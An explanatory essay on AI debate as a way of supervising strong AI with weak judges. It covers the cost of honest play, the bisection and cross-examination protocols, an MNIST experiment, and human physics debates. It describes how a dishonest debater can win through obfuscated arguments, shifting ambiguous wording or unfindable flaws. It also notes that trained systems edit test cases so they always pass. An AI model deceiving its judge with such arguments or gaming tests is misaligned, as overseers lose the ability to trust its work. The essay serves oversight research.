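# The extra computational cost of honest play in AI debate

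## What debate is, and three ways to count the cost of honesty

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems argue over a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and the winner gets a reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, a paper from OpenAI. They hoped that a person who could not check a very long argument might still be able to check the one line on which two strong opponents end up disagreeing.

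Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. AI systems learn partly from rewards, so a person or program has to decide which outputs to reward. A computer can grade a sum or a game of Go, but nobody has a quick way to grade a large program or a research paper, and a grader who misses errors ends up rewarding them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software training, where systems often edit the test cases so that they always pass instead of solving the problem.

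A debate protocol sets who speaks when, what the judge checks and how each side earns its reward. In the 2018 version, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge names a winner, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Neither system is told to lie, and both may give the same answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the game with code review. One system, Alice, writes a large pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a shared program). A second system, Bob, reviews it and claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice steps through the function on that input to show that the value is right. Bob picks one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library does not behave as Alice says.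 Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the production machines run a different version from the one documented. The judge then only has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the pull request.

### Asserting, knowing and locating

The judge needs little computation in this exchange because Bob had already done the most demanding part, finding the spot. A debate like this one contains three tasks, which can require vastly different amounts of computation.

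Alice needs only one sentence to claim that the code works, though she may add a page of plausible comments. Finding out that the claim is false takes more work. Bob might run the program on a few hundred inputs and get one wrong output. Showing the judge where the error is takes even more work, because Bob has to trace the wrong output back through the program to a step small enough for a person to check.

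In code review, finding a flaw you know exists may take an afternoon, but in arithmetic it can take far longer. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly find that the claim is false with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard check for primality. The test won't give him the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them; the RSA encryption system depends on that difficulty. A judge who accepted the test could settle the debate immediately. But suppose the debate has to go through Alice's own argument, which is that no factor lies in this range of numbers, none in the next range, and so on. Bob knows that one of those statements is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. An argument like Alice's, with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, is usually called an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen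 and colleagues take the primality example from earlier work by Beth Barnes.

Li and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Finding the flaw in an argument may take much more computation than making up the argument, which is a serious obstacle unless the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The cost of honest play bears on the central claim of the debate proposal. Irving and colleagues wrote, "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They offered some evidence for this claim and said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

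Everyday experience suggests the opposite. According to Brandolini's law, refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, proposed the law in January 2013. In an account reproduced in the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched an Italian political talk show. The account includes no measurement, so the factor of ten is best read as a figure of speech. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law*, a newsletter piece, describes the law as a general observation rather than an empirical fact. It also includes a weaker version that should hold more widely, which is that nonsense often takes more energy to refute than to create.

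Debate might escape the law because Bob has a smaller job than someone debunking claims in public. A public debunker has to deal with every false claim, in front of an audience that may have stopped listening. Under the 2018 rules, a debater needs to expose only one flaw, however many arguments the opponent has made. This helps when flaws are easy to find, but not with the 600-digit number, where there is only one flaw and Bob cannot expose it.

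### Honest overhead, and what to divide by

The honest debater defends the correct answer and follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes. Honest overhead is the computation that debater needs to win, divided by a baseline. Papers on debate use at least three baselines, often without distinguishing them.

One baseline is the compute needed to solve the question alone, with no opponent and no judge. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that playing the debate game might take more model capacity than simply knowing the answer, which would make systems trained by debate weaker than their rivals and developers less likely to use them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this worry by aiming for debates in which the side arguing for the correct solution needs little more compute than it would take to solve the problem by itself.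 In the paper's simplest results, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps for a computation of T steps. For a million steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the overhead is roughly twentyfold, times a constant that the notation omits.

The honest debater's computation can also be measured against the opponent's. This matters because debate fails when the debaters are unequal in strength. Irving and colleagues noted that a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't expose, and suggested using the same network for both. But equal strength is enough only if the honest debater doesn't need more computation than the opponent. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore aimed for an honest debater who wins with computation comparable to the opponent's. Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes ten times the effort of producing it, is a comparison of the same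 kind.

The last measure counts how many questions a person has to answer, or how many times the debate has to run before a lie is found. It matters because human time is scarce. The 2023 protocols need only a constant number of human answers in the basic case, however long the computation. Li and colleagues count reruns instead. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob picks one at random according to a formula, and the process repeats for several levels, so a single debate has only a modest chance of reaching the lie. In their example, a claim has 99 subclaims. If every claim splits that way for three levels, there are 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 final claims, but the number of debates needed grows like 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, times a logarithmic factor, provided the conclusion at each level does not depend on just a few of its subclaims.

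None of these measures can be converted into another. Suppose a question takes a million steps to solve alone, a liar produces a false answer in a thousand steps, and the honest debater wins after two million steps and one question to the human judge. The honest debater has used 2 times the computation needed to solve the question alone and 2,000 times the opponent's computation, and the judge has given one answer. If the liar instead uses a billion steps to produce a cleverer lie that the honest debater beats just as easily, the ratio to the opponent's computation drops to 0.002, even though the honest debater does the same work.

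Li and colleagues note in a footnote that applying the 2023 protocol to their tree of subclaims would mean asking the human only one question. The running time would still grow with the full size of the tree (970,299 in the example above), and they call this infeasible in most cases. The 2023 protocol is therefore preferable if we count only human answers, but not if we count computing costs.

It also matters whether the extra computation is needed only in training or every time the system is used. Irving and colleagues point out that a system trained by debate can answer questions without debating once training is over. Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023 keep the debate running during use, without any people in it, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection. A tenfold overhead then recurs with every question instead of ending with training.

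### Growth rates

Theorists usually describe an overhead by how fast it grows with the length of the question, n, rather than as a single number. An overhead of n² steps is polynomial, and one of 2ⁿ steps is exponential. At n = 10, these are 100 and 1,024 steps. At n = 20, they are 400 and about a million. At n = 80, the polynomial overhead is 6,400 steps, while the exponential one would take a computer doing a billion steps a second some 38 million years.

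Growth rates leave out constant factors, so a polynomial protocol can still need too much computation to run on any question of practical size. But they do distinguish problems where a developer can supply enough computation from those where no feasible amount would be enough. If Brandolini's factor of ten stayed at ten while questions grew longer, a developer could give the critic ten times the computation. The alignment team's research agenda at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a much worse case, in which a dishonest debater can produce, in polynomial time, an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute.

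### The judge as a black box

To prove anything about debate, theorists need a mathematical stand-in for the human judge. They use a human-judgment oracle, which takes one small question and returns yes or no. In an example by Brown-Cohen and colleagues about a review of research on caffeine and learning, a typical query is "Does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?" Everyone in the debate may query the oracle, but nobody may look inside it.

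In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a strong but untrusted prover and is convinced only of true claims. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why the theory of these proofs does not simply carry over to computations that depend on human judgment. The classical results assume that the computation is a fully specified program, and human judgment is not one. Once a computation can consult a black box, some of the field's most famous theorems no longer hold. Adding a second prover who argues the other side restores much of the lost power, which is the theoretical case for using debate instead of having one system explain itself.

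Chen and colleagues think that requiring a second prover may be too demanding. Debate assumes two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic. They show that a single prover is enough for computations whose result still holds when a small fraction of the oracle queries are answered wrongly.

The oracle also hides some of the debaters' computation. A person answers the judge's queries, but a debater that queries the oracle is predicting what a person would say, based on its training. In the theorems, each prediction counts as one step, however much computation a language model would need to make a good one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can simulate human judgment, and that the human judgments themselves are fallible.

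### Completeness, soundness and the opponent one plans for

A protocol has completeness if an honest debater can defend a true claim against any opponent. It has soundness if an honest debater can defeat a false claim, whoever defends it. Without completeness the judge rejects good work, and without soundness bad work earns a reward. Alice does the computation needed for completeness when the code is right, and Bob does the computation needed for soundness when it is wrong, so a protocol can require little computation from one of them and a prohibitive amount from the other.

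When human judgments vary from one person to the next, neither guarantee is absolute. In one of the 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a true claim wins at least three times in five and a false claim at most two times in five. Running the same debate 101 times independently and taking the majority verdict gives the right answer about 98 per cent of the time, but takes 101 times as much computation.

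"Honest" in these theorems means giving the correct answer and playing by the prescribed strategy. UK AISI says that debate currently "targets correctness, rather than honesty". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one consequence of this, which is that a debater can win with the correct verdict and accurate reports and still slant the judge's impression through the choice, framing and order of true claims.

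The remaining question is how much the honest debater has to know about the opponent. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other side does. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a weaker requirement, in which one player commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it and responds as well as possible. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy, but a player who sees the other's hand before choosing can win every round.

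In the 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob moves second in the sense that his strategy can depend on Alice's. For every dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has one that limits Alice's average winnings over many questions. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by playing Alice's repeatedly against itself, so Alice's must be fixed first. Bob's computation is therefore naturally measured relative to Alice's.

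Li and colleagues prove that honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides in their protocol, on every question rather than only on average. Bob follows the same procedure against every Alice, so they can state the extra computation as a number of reruns, without reference to how much computation Alice used. They add that training toward a dominant strategy is in practice much more stable and tractable than training toward a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they do not test this experimentally. If they are right, a protocol with a worse theoretical bound could still take less compute to train.

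## The 2018 proposal, with debaters of unlimited computing power

In the theory behind *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues limit the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. Under that assumption, the honest debater always has a winning reply, and the computation needed to find it is not counted.

### One path through a tree of arguments

The proposal's first example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who can compare two destinations prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

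The possible debates form a tree, with the question at the root and a branch for each statement a debater could make at each turn. Fully explaining why one destination beats another would take the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it and relies on the debaters to have made their strongest statement each time. Alice cannot take back a losing answer. If she gives up on Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

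The board game Go works the same way. A beginner can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a Go program far stronger than any person, is good. But if two copies of AlphaZero play the game out from that move, the beginner only has to count the score.

The tree of possible debates grows much faster than the length of a single debate. If a debater chooses between two statements at each turn and a debate lasts 100 statements, the judge reads 100 statements, while the tree contains 2¹⁰⁰ possible debates, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A debater that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

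### Debate = PSPACE

To turn this idea into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP, such as filling in a large Sudoku, which can be hard even though a completed grid is easy to check.

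When Bob can reply to Alice, she wins if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

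The proof is short because it relies on a textbook theorem. Every PSPACE problem can be written so that the answer is yes exactly when there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which a polynomial-time check succeeds. Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and the other even-numbered values, Bob chooses the odd-numbered ones, and the judge runs the check. If the answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob can win whatever Alice does.

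Debates of polynomial length can't solve problems beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn and keeping only the current one in memory. This takes little memory but exponential time, and the theorem doesn't limit the debaters' computing time. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

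### Halving a disputed computation

Irving and colleagues describe a game for long simulations that makes the cost easier to see. Suppose a program runs for T = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps and Alice reports the wrong output. The judge can check one step of the program but not a million. So Alice has to state the program's memory after step 524,288, and Bob says which half of the run contains an error. Alice then states the memory at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about one step, which the judge checks.

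Bob wins only if every half he picks contains an error. To find such a half, he runs the program from the start to the midpoint and compares his result with Alice's. If they differ, the first half contains an error. If they match, the second half contains one, because it begins in a correct state and ends in a wrong one. Either way, the next disputed stretch begins in a correct state, so he can do the same again with half as many steps. These runs take 524,288 + 262,144 + … + 1 = 1,048,575 steps. He also needed one full run to find out that Alice's output was wrong, so his total is about twice the length of the program. If he saved every state from that first run, he needs only 20 lookups after it.

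Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out these costs formally in 2023. Their honest Alice runs the program once and reads the midpoints from her record. Their honest Bob reruns both halves in every round, which is wasteful, but his total computation still grows only in proportion to T. The additional factor of log T in their bound, which is 20 here, comes from tracking the machine's position at each step, not from the debate's 20 rounds.

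A liar who wants to be hard to catch has to do nearly as much work. She could run the program with one false step and continue correctly from there. If Bob guessed at each round, he would land on that step once in 1,048,576 debates on average, but he always finds it if he reruns the program. His overhead is therefore about 2, whether we divide his computation by the amount needed to solve the problem alone or by the amount this opponent uses.

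This changes when the program gets longer, because the judge's work grows with the number of rounds, while Bob's grows with the length of the program, which doubles with every extra round. For a program of 2⁸⁰ steps, the judge follows 80 rounds instead of 20, but Bob has to run all 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take an ordinary computer millions of years. The 2018 theorem covers this case too, since it assumes an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues objected to that assumption, so they designed protocols for honest debaters with polynomial time.

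A shortcut can reduce the computation Bob needs without making it manageable. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰, of which 43,390 are below 2¹⁹. Suppose Alice claims 82,026 in all, with 43,391 in the lower half and 38,635 in the upper half. Bob has counted them and disputes the lower half. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. At this size Bob needs at most about a million primality tests. For numbers of n bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, so counting the primes of up to 160 bits again takes Bob about 2⁸⁰ steps, while Alice only has to choose two numbers that add up to her total.

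Bob is worst off when Alice claims that something doesn't exist. Suppose she says that no 128-bit key opens a certain encrypted file. She splits the possible keys in half and says that neither half contains a working key, which takes no computation. Bob picks a half, and they repeat this until one key is left, which the judge tries. If Bob already has the key, he picks the half that contains it each of the 128 times and wins with almost no computation. If he doesn't, he may have to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. Knowing that a key must exist because somebody encrypted the file doesn't help him, just as it didn't help to know that the 600-digit number had factors. With a 20-bit key, the search would take at most 1,048,576 tries, no worse than rerunning the program.

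Bob can face a search of this kind even when the disputed work is fairly short. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that follows up the 2023 paper, considers AI systems that have learned shortcuts people can't check directly. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 such shortcuts, and each one expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob knows which shortcut to dispute, Alice can list all 1,000 and expand only that one, for a total of about 2,000 steps. But if one shortcut is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to check all of them, which takes the full million steps.

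### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The PSPACE theorem can't settle whether honest play takes more computation than lying, because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It shows that a winning reply to every lie exists, but not that finding the reply takes less computation than inventing the lie.

Irving and colleagues rest more of their case on the difficulty of keeping lies consistent. When they announced the proposal on 3 May 2018, they released a web page where people could play a debate game about a photograph. Two players see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. The players argue in ordinary language, and each may show the judge one pixel. In their example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to say something else, so he claims it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass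 would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. She can read her facts off the picture, but Bob has to invent facts that fit everything around them, and each new claim gives him more to keep consistent.

The researchers concluded from informal play that lying in this game is extremely difficult for anyone who knows how to play. This is plausible, but they didn't test it formally. The game also favors the honest player, who can see the answer. In the encrypted file example the advantage is reversed, because Alice claims that something is absent and so has nothing to invent, while Bob has to find something he can't see.

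If the claim is true, they hope that both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own). They also hope that ordinary training methods would get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as strong as systems trained without any safety measures.

Irving and colleagues raise many doubts about their own proposal. Several concern the judge, who may refuse to give up a false belief or fail to check a step in a proof full of unfamiliar terms. The doubts about training matter more for how much computation debate needs, because real debaters will never play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call their hope for honest behaviour near the optimum "far from a solid argument". They also describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest,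 forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then lose for a while to a system that goes back to lying.

Random events cause a different problem. Suppose the disputed program simulates 1,048,576 coin flips and Alice reports that every one came up heads. Bob can't refute her by repeatedly halving the run, because any single flip could well have come up heads, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem does hold if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but they think real systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game.

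"AI Safety via Debate" suggests a partial remedy for lies that are hard to spot: letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes. Intentional lies would then become "trivial to discover if not to refute". This would help Bob against a liar who knows where her false step is. It would not help with the encrypted file or the 600-digit number, where Alice doesn't know either.

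Irving and colleagues also suggest rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance, provided it can defend the admission against its opponent. In their worked example, Alice says that a game with no fixed length will run too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves, and proves it by delaying her loss beyond move 100. This example covers a debate that runs out of turns, but they don't explain how Bob could prove that he has run out of computing power, or how a judge could tell this apart from having no case.

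### The experiment with handwritten digits

The paper's only measured evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. The judge was right 48.2 per cent of the time with 4 pixels and 59.4 per cent with 6.

In the debate, both players see the whole image. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time until 4 or 6 are showing, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits it rates as more likely. Neither player can misreport a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that mislead. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar doesn't have to name a digit in advance and wins if the judge settles on any wrong one.

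| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures give the judge's accuracy, which for the debates is averaged over which player moves first. Commitment makes most of the difference at 4 pixels. This fits the argument about trees, because a liar who has to declare a position at the start can't pick the lie that best fits the pixels already revealed. The judge's remaining mistakes are concentrated on 8s and 9s. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only nonzero pixels. Without that rule, an honest player could rule out an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

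Both players in this experiment chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, with no network trained to debate. The method tries out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Each move used 10,000 continuations, so a six-pixel game takes 60,000, or 30,000 per player. Each continuation ends with a call to the judge network, and making that many calls for a single verdict would be impossible with a human judge. The search was still far from complete, since an image with 150 nonzero pixels allows about 10 trillion ways to reveal six of them in order.

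Irving and colleagues tilted the game towards the liar by playing all nine wrong digits for each image and counting a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. But both players had the same search budget per move in every game they report, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra continuations a liar would need to overcome the honest player's lead, or whether the honest player would keep that lead with half the budget. It measures how often the honest player wins when the budgets are equal, in a game where every statement is true and there is no hidden flaw to find. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík later showed how to use debate to train an image classifier.

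### Questioning copies of the same debater

The halving game also requires the judge to read the program's entire memory at each midpoint. For a program that uses a gigabyte, that comes to 20 gigabytes over 20 rounds. If Alice gives a summary instead, she can leave it vague, then interpret it as one state when Bob attacks the first half and as a different state when he attacks the second.

Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, offers a way to stop this. Bob can question copies of Alice that can't communicate with each other and haven't seen which half he went on to attack. He asks two copies for the same bit of the memory at the midpoint. If their answers differ, he shows the judge the contradiction. If the copies always agree, Alice is in effect committed to one complete state, although nobody has written it down, and Bob can attack whichever half that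 state makes false. This is easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that a developer can question the same model again with the earlier debate messages deleted from its input.

Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions may be exponentially long, far too long to state in a debate. The judge still reads very little, but to choose which bit to ask about, Bob has to know where an exponentially long computation went wrong.

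*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little the judge needs to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. It considers a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong, a move the paper also calls cross-examination. For a circuit of 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, the judge can settle the dispute by reading 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob named and 3 give that gate's output and its two inputs.

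For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read provably grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This count excludes the million values Alice writes down and the computation Bob uses to find the wrong one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the 2018 theorem and the 2020 extension both assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which leaves open whether real models could carry out the honest strategies efficiently and whether a dishonest debater gains an advantage once computing power is limited.

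## Human debates, and arguments whose flaw cannot be found

People have limited time and can't look everywhere for a mistake, so a debate between people can show what happens when the honest side runs out of time to search. In early 2020, *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described debates they had run at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Debaters who understood physics stood in for the AI systems, and people who knew less physics acted as judges. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a worse answer and could use any trick. The team reasoned that if no set of rules lets a layperson get good answers from rival experts, it will probably be hard to train superhuman systems through debate too.

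### Physics puzzles and a growing rulebook

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue over whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often get wrong, debaters reliably get right, and no single argument can settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, because videos show what a slinky does but none of the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

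At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged the transcripts but rushed. The team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. After that the team stopped looking for small statistical improvements and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes, which would make honesty's advantage obvious. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes how they later screened judges, keeping people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

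In free-text debates, the dishonest debaters often won by refusing to commit to a clear position. In one exchange about the ice, a debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked a new question instead of answering. To stop this, the team introduced rounds. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, the other objects, and the next round covers only one disputed objection. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

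This made ambiguous wording more useful to the liar. One dishonest argument was that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The liar chose whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. Cross-examining copies of the liar removes this choice. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters told each other in advance what they meant and went back to an earlier round when an answer surprised them.

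If the rules let a randomly chosen debater decide which claim to examine next, the liar could also waste time by returning to the same side issue whenever he is chosen. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Barnes explained that an honest debater can give up points several times, because reaching a clear flaw wins them all back. A liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a flaw.

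The debates also needed a rule for comparing probabilities. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim is 98 per cent likely and the liar says 99.99 per cent. Such claims turn out true 98 times in a hundred, and each time the liar's number looks better, so training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. The team switched to a score that measures how strongly the outcome favours one number over the other. With natural logarithms, the liar gains about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, for a net loss of roughly 8.6.

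Most of these rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw in the opponent's argument is, but they help much less if the debater knows only that there is one.

### Arguing for something false without knowing where the lie is

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She argued that the pressure must be higher in one pipe, so its water must go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't point to the faulty step.

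The perpetual motion argument is short, and a judge might well have accepted it. But the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. Debate was supposed to avoid this by reducing the dispute to one small claim.

By the end of 2020, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct a similar argument for every physics question they were studying. They called these obfuscated arguments. Neither debater can find the flaw, as with Alice's claim about the 600-digit number, because only a few steps are bad and there are too many steps to search at random. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

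Their example from formal logic shows how someone can write such an argument without special knowledge. Alice wants to prove a false statement, F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. An "implies" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, only her second claim is false, and if A is false, only her first claim is false. Bob knows that exactly one of the two is false, but he can't say which without working out whether A is true.

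Alice then supports each claim in the same way. To support A, she picks B, another statement with even odds of being true, and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. She supports "A implies F" in the same way with a statement C. The argument now rests on four claims, and one of them is false whichever of A, B and C are true.

| Alice's claim | A true, C true | A true, C false | A false, B true | A false, B false |
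|---|---|---|---|---|
| B implies A | true | true | **false** | true |
| If B implies A, then A | true | true | true | **false** |
| C implies "A implies F" | **false** | true | true | true |
| If C implies "A implies F", then A implies F | true | **false** | true | true |

Each of the four claims has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After 20 rounds of splitting, the full argument has 1,048,576 claims at the bottom, and still only one is false. Alice never has to write them all out, because each debate follows a single path and she states only two claims per round, 40 in total. Bob can follow the false claim down by answering one hard question per round, settling A, then B or C, and so on. If he can't, he has to guess 20 times in a row and succeeds in about one debate in a million.

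In physics, the method is less exact. Alice picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that her answer follows from it. After she repeats this many times, either the claim under discussion happens to be true, or she has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily defend a false answer.

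### The arithmetic of the primality example

The 600-digit number that Alice calls prime is the simplest case to quantify. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a published number of the same kind. Their liar divides the possible factors into those below some value X and those above it, choosing X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side. Bob's odds fall faster if she uses more groups.

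Bob already knows from the Miller–Rabin test that the number isn't prime. Every number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice only has to cover the range up to the square root, which contains about 10³⁰⁰ numbers. She divides it into q = 10 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks an interval, Alice divides that one into ten, and they repeat this for d rounds. Bob knows that at least one of the first ten claims is false. If the evidence gives him no reason to prefer one interval to another, he has a 1/q chance of picking the right one in each round and a 1/q^d chance of doing so in all d rounds. For q = 10 and d = 6, this is one in a million.

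By then Alice has written 60 short statements, using almost no computation. One wrong guess ruins Bob's case, because everything Alice says about an interval without a factor is true. Bob would need about 693,000 debates for an even chance of guessing right at least once.

Even after correct guesses in all six rounds, the last interval would still contain about 10²⁹⁴ numbers, far too many for a judge to check. Narrowing the interval to a single number that the judge can test by division would take about 300 rounds, and a guesser would have about a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of reaching the factor. The honest strategy that works is to factor the number first. Bob could then pick the right interval every time with hardly any further computation.

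Bob's overhead is therefore the computation needed for factoring divided by a baseline. The baseline may be the computation needed to run the Miller–Rabin test, which is all it takes to answer the question alone, or to write Alice's few lines of text. With the best methods known for ordinary computers, both ratios grow faster than any polynomial in the number of digits.

Alice can defend a false claim without cryptography, even if her argument has several flaws. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which both debaters can count small blocks exactly but have to estimate anything larger. Suppose both know that a region contains 1,000 objects, and Alice claims 1,008. She adjusts her best estimates for the two halves to add up to 1,008, which puts about four extra objects in each half. Bob's estimates aren't accurate enough to tell him which half is worse. If the region has 1,024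 blocks and the extra objects end up in eight different ones, ten rounds of guessing take Bob to a block with a wrong count in 8 debates out of 1,024, or one in 128. In the other 127, Alice's final claim is correct.

### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

In the primality case, Bob has a good reply, which is to present the Miller–Rabin test with a proof that it works. Alice can answer that she knows there is a mistake in the proof but can't find it, which is what Bob says about her intervals. When Filan objected that people can check efficiently whether a number is prime, Barnes agreed that this proof is not very long and that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than finding the factors. She and Christiano don't think the example would defeat debate, because Bob could convince a judge that somebody would have found a mistake in his proof by now. Nobody could argue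 that a factor in one of Alice's intervals would have been found by now.

This reply only works when the honest argument is short or familiar. When both arguments are long, a judge who accepts any argument in which the opponent can't locate a flaw will let Alice win with her obfuscated one. If the judge instead rejects all such arguments, Alice can defeat Bob's honest ones by claiming that they must contain a flaw somewhere. Checking a sample of steps doesn't help much either, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct, as every step in the honest one is. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no error.

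Honest arguments about physics were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two, and one already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The widest gap between the two debaters' probabilities for any claim at the bottom of the argument was about 100 per cent against 96. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Even that might not be enough, because if an argument has 60 steps that must all hold, and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each one independently, the whole argument has only a 55 per cent chance of being right.

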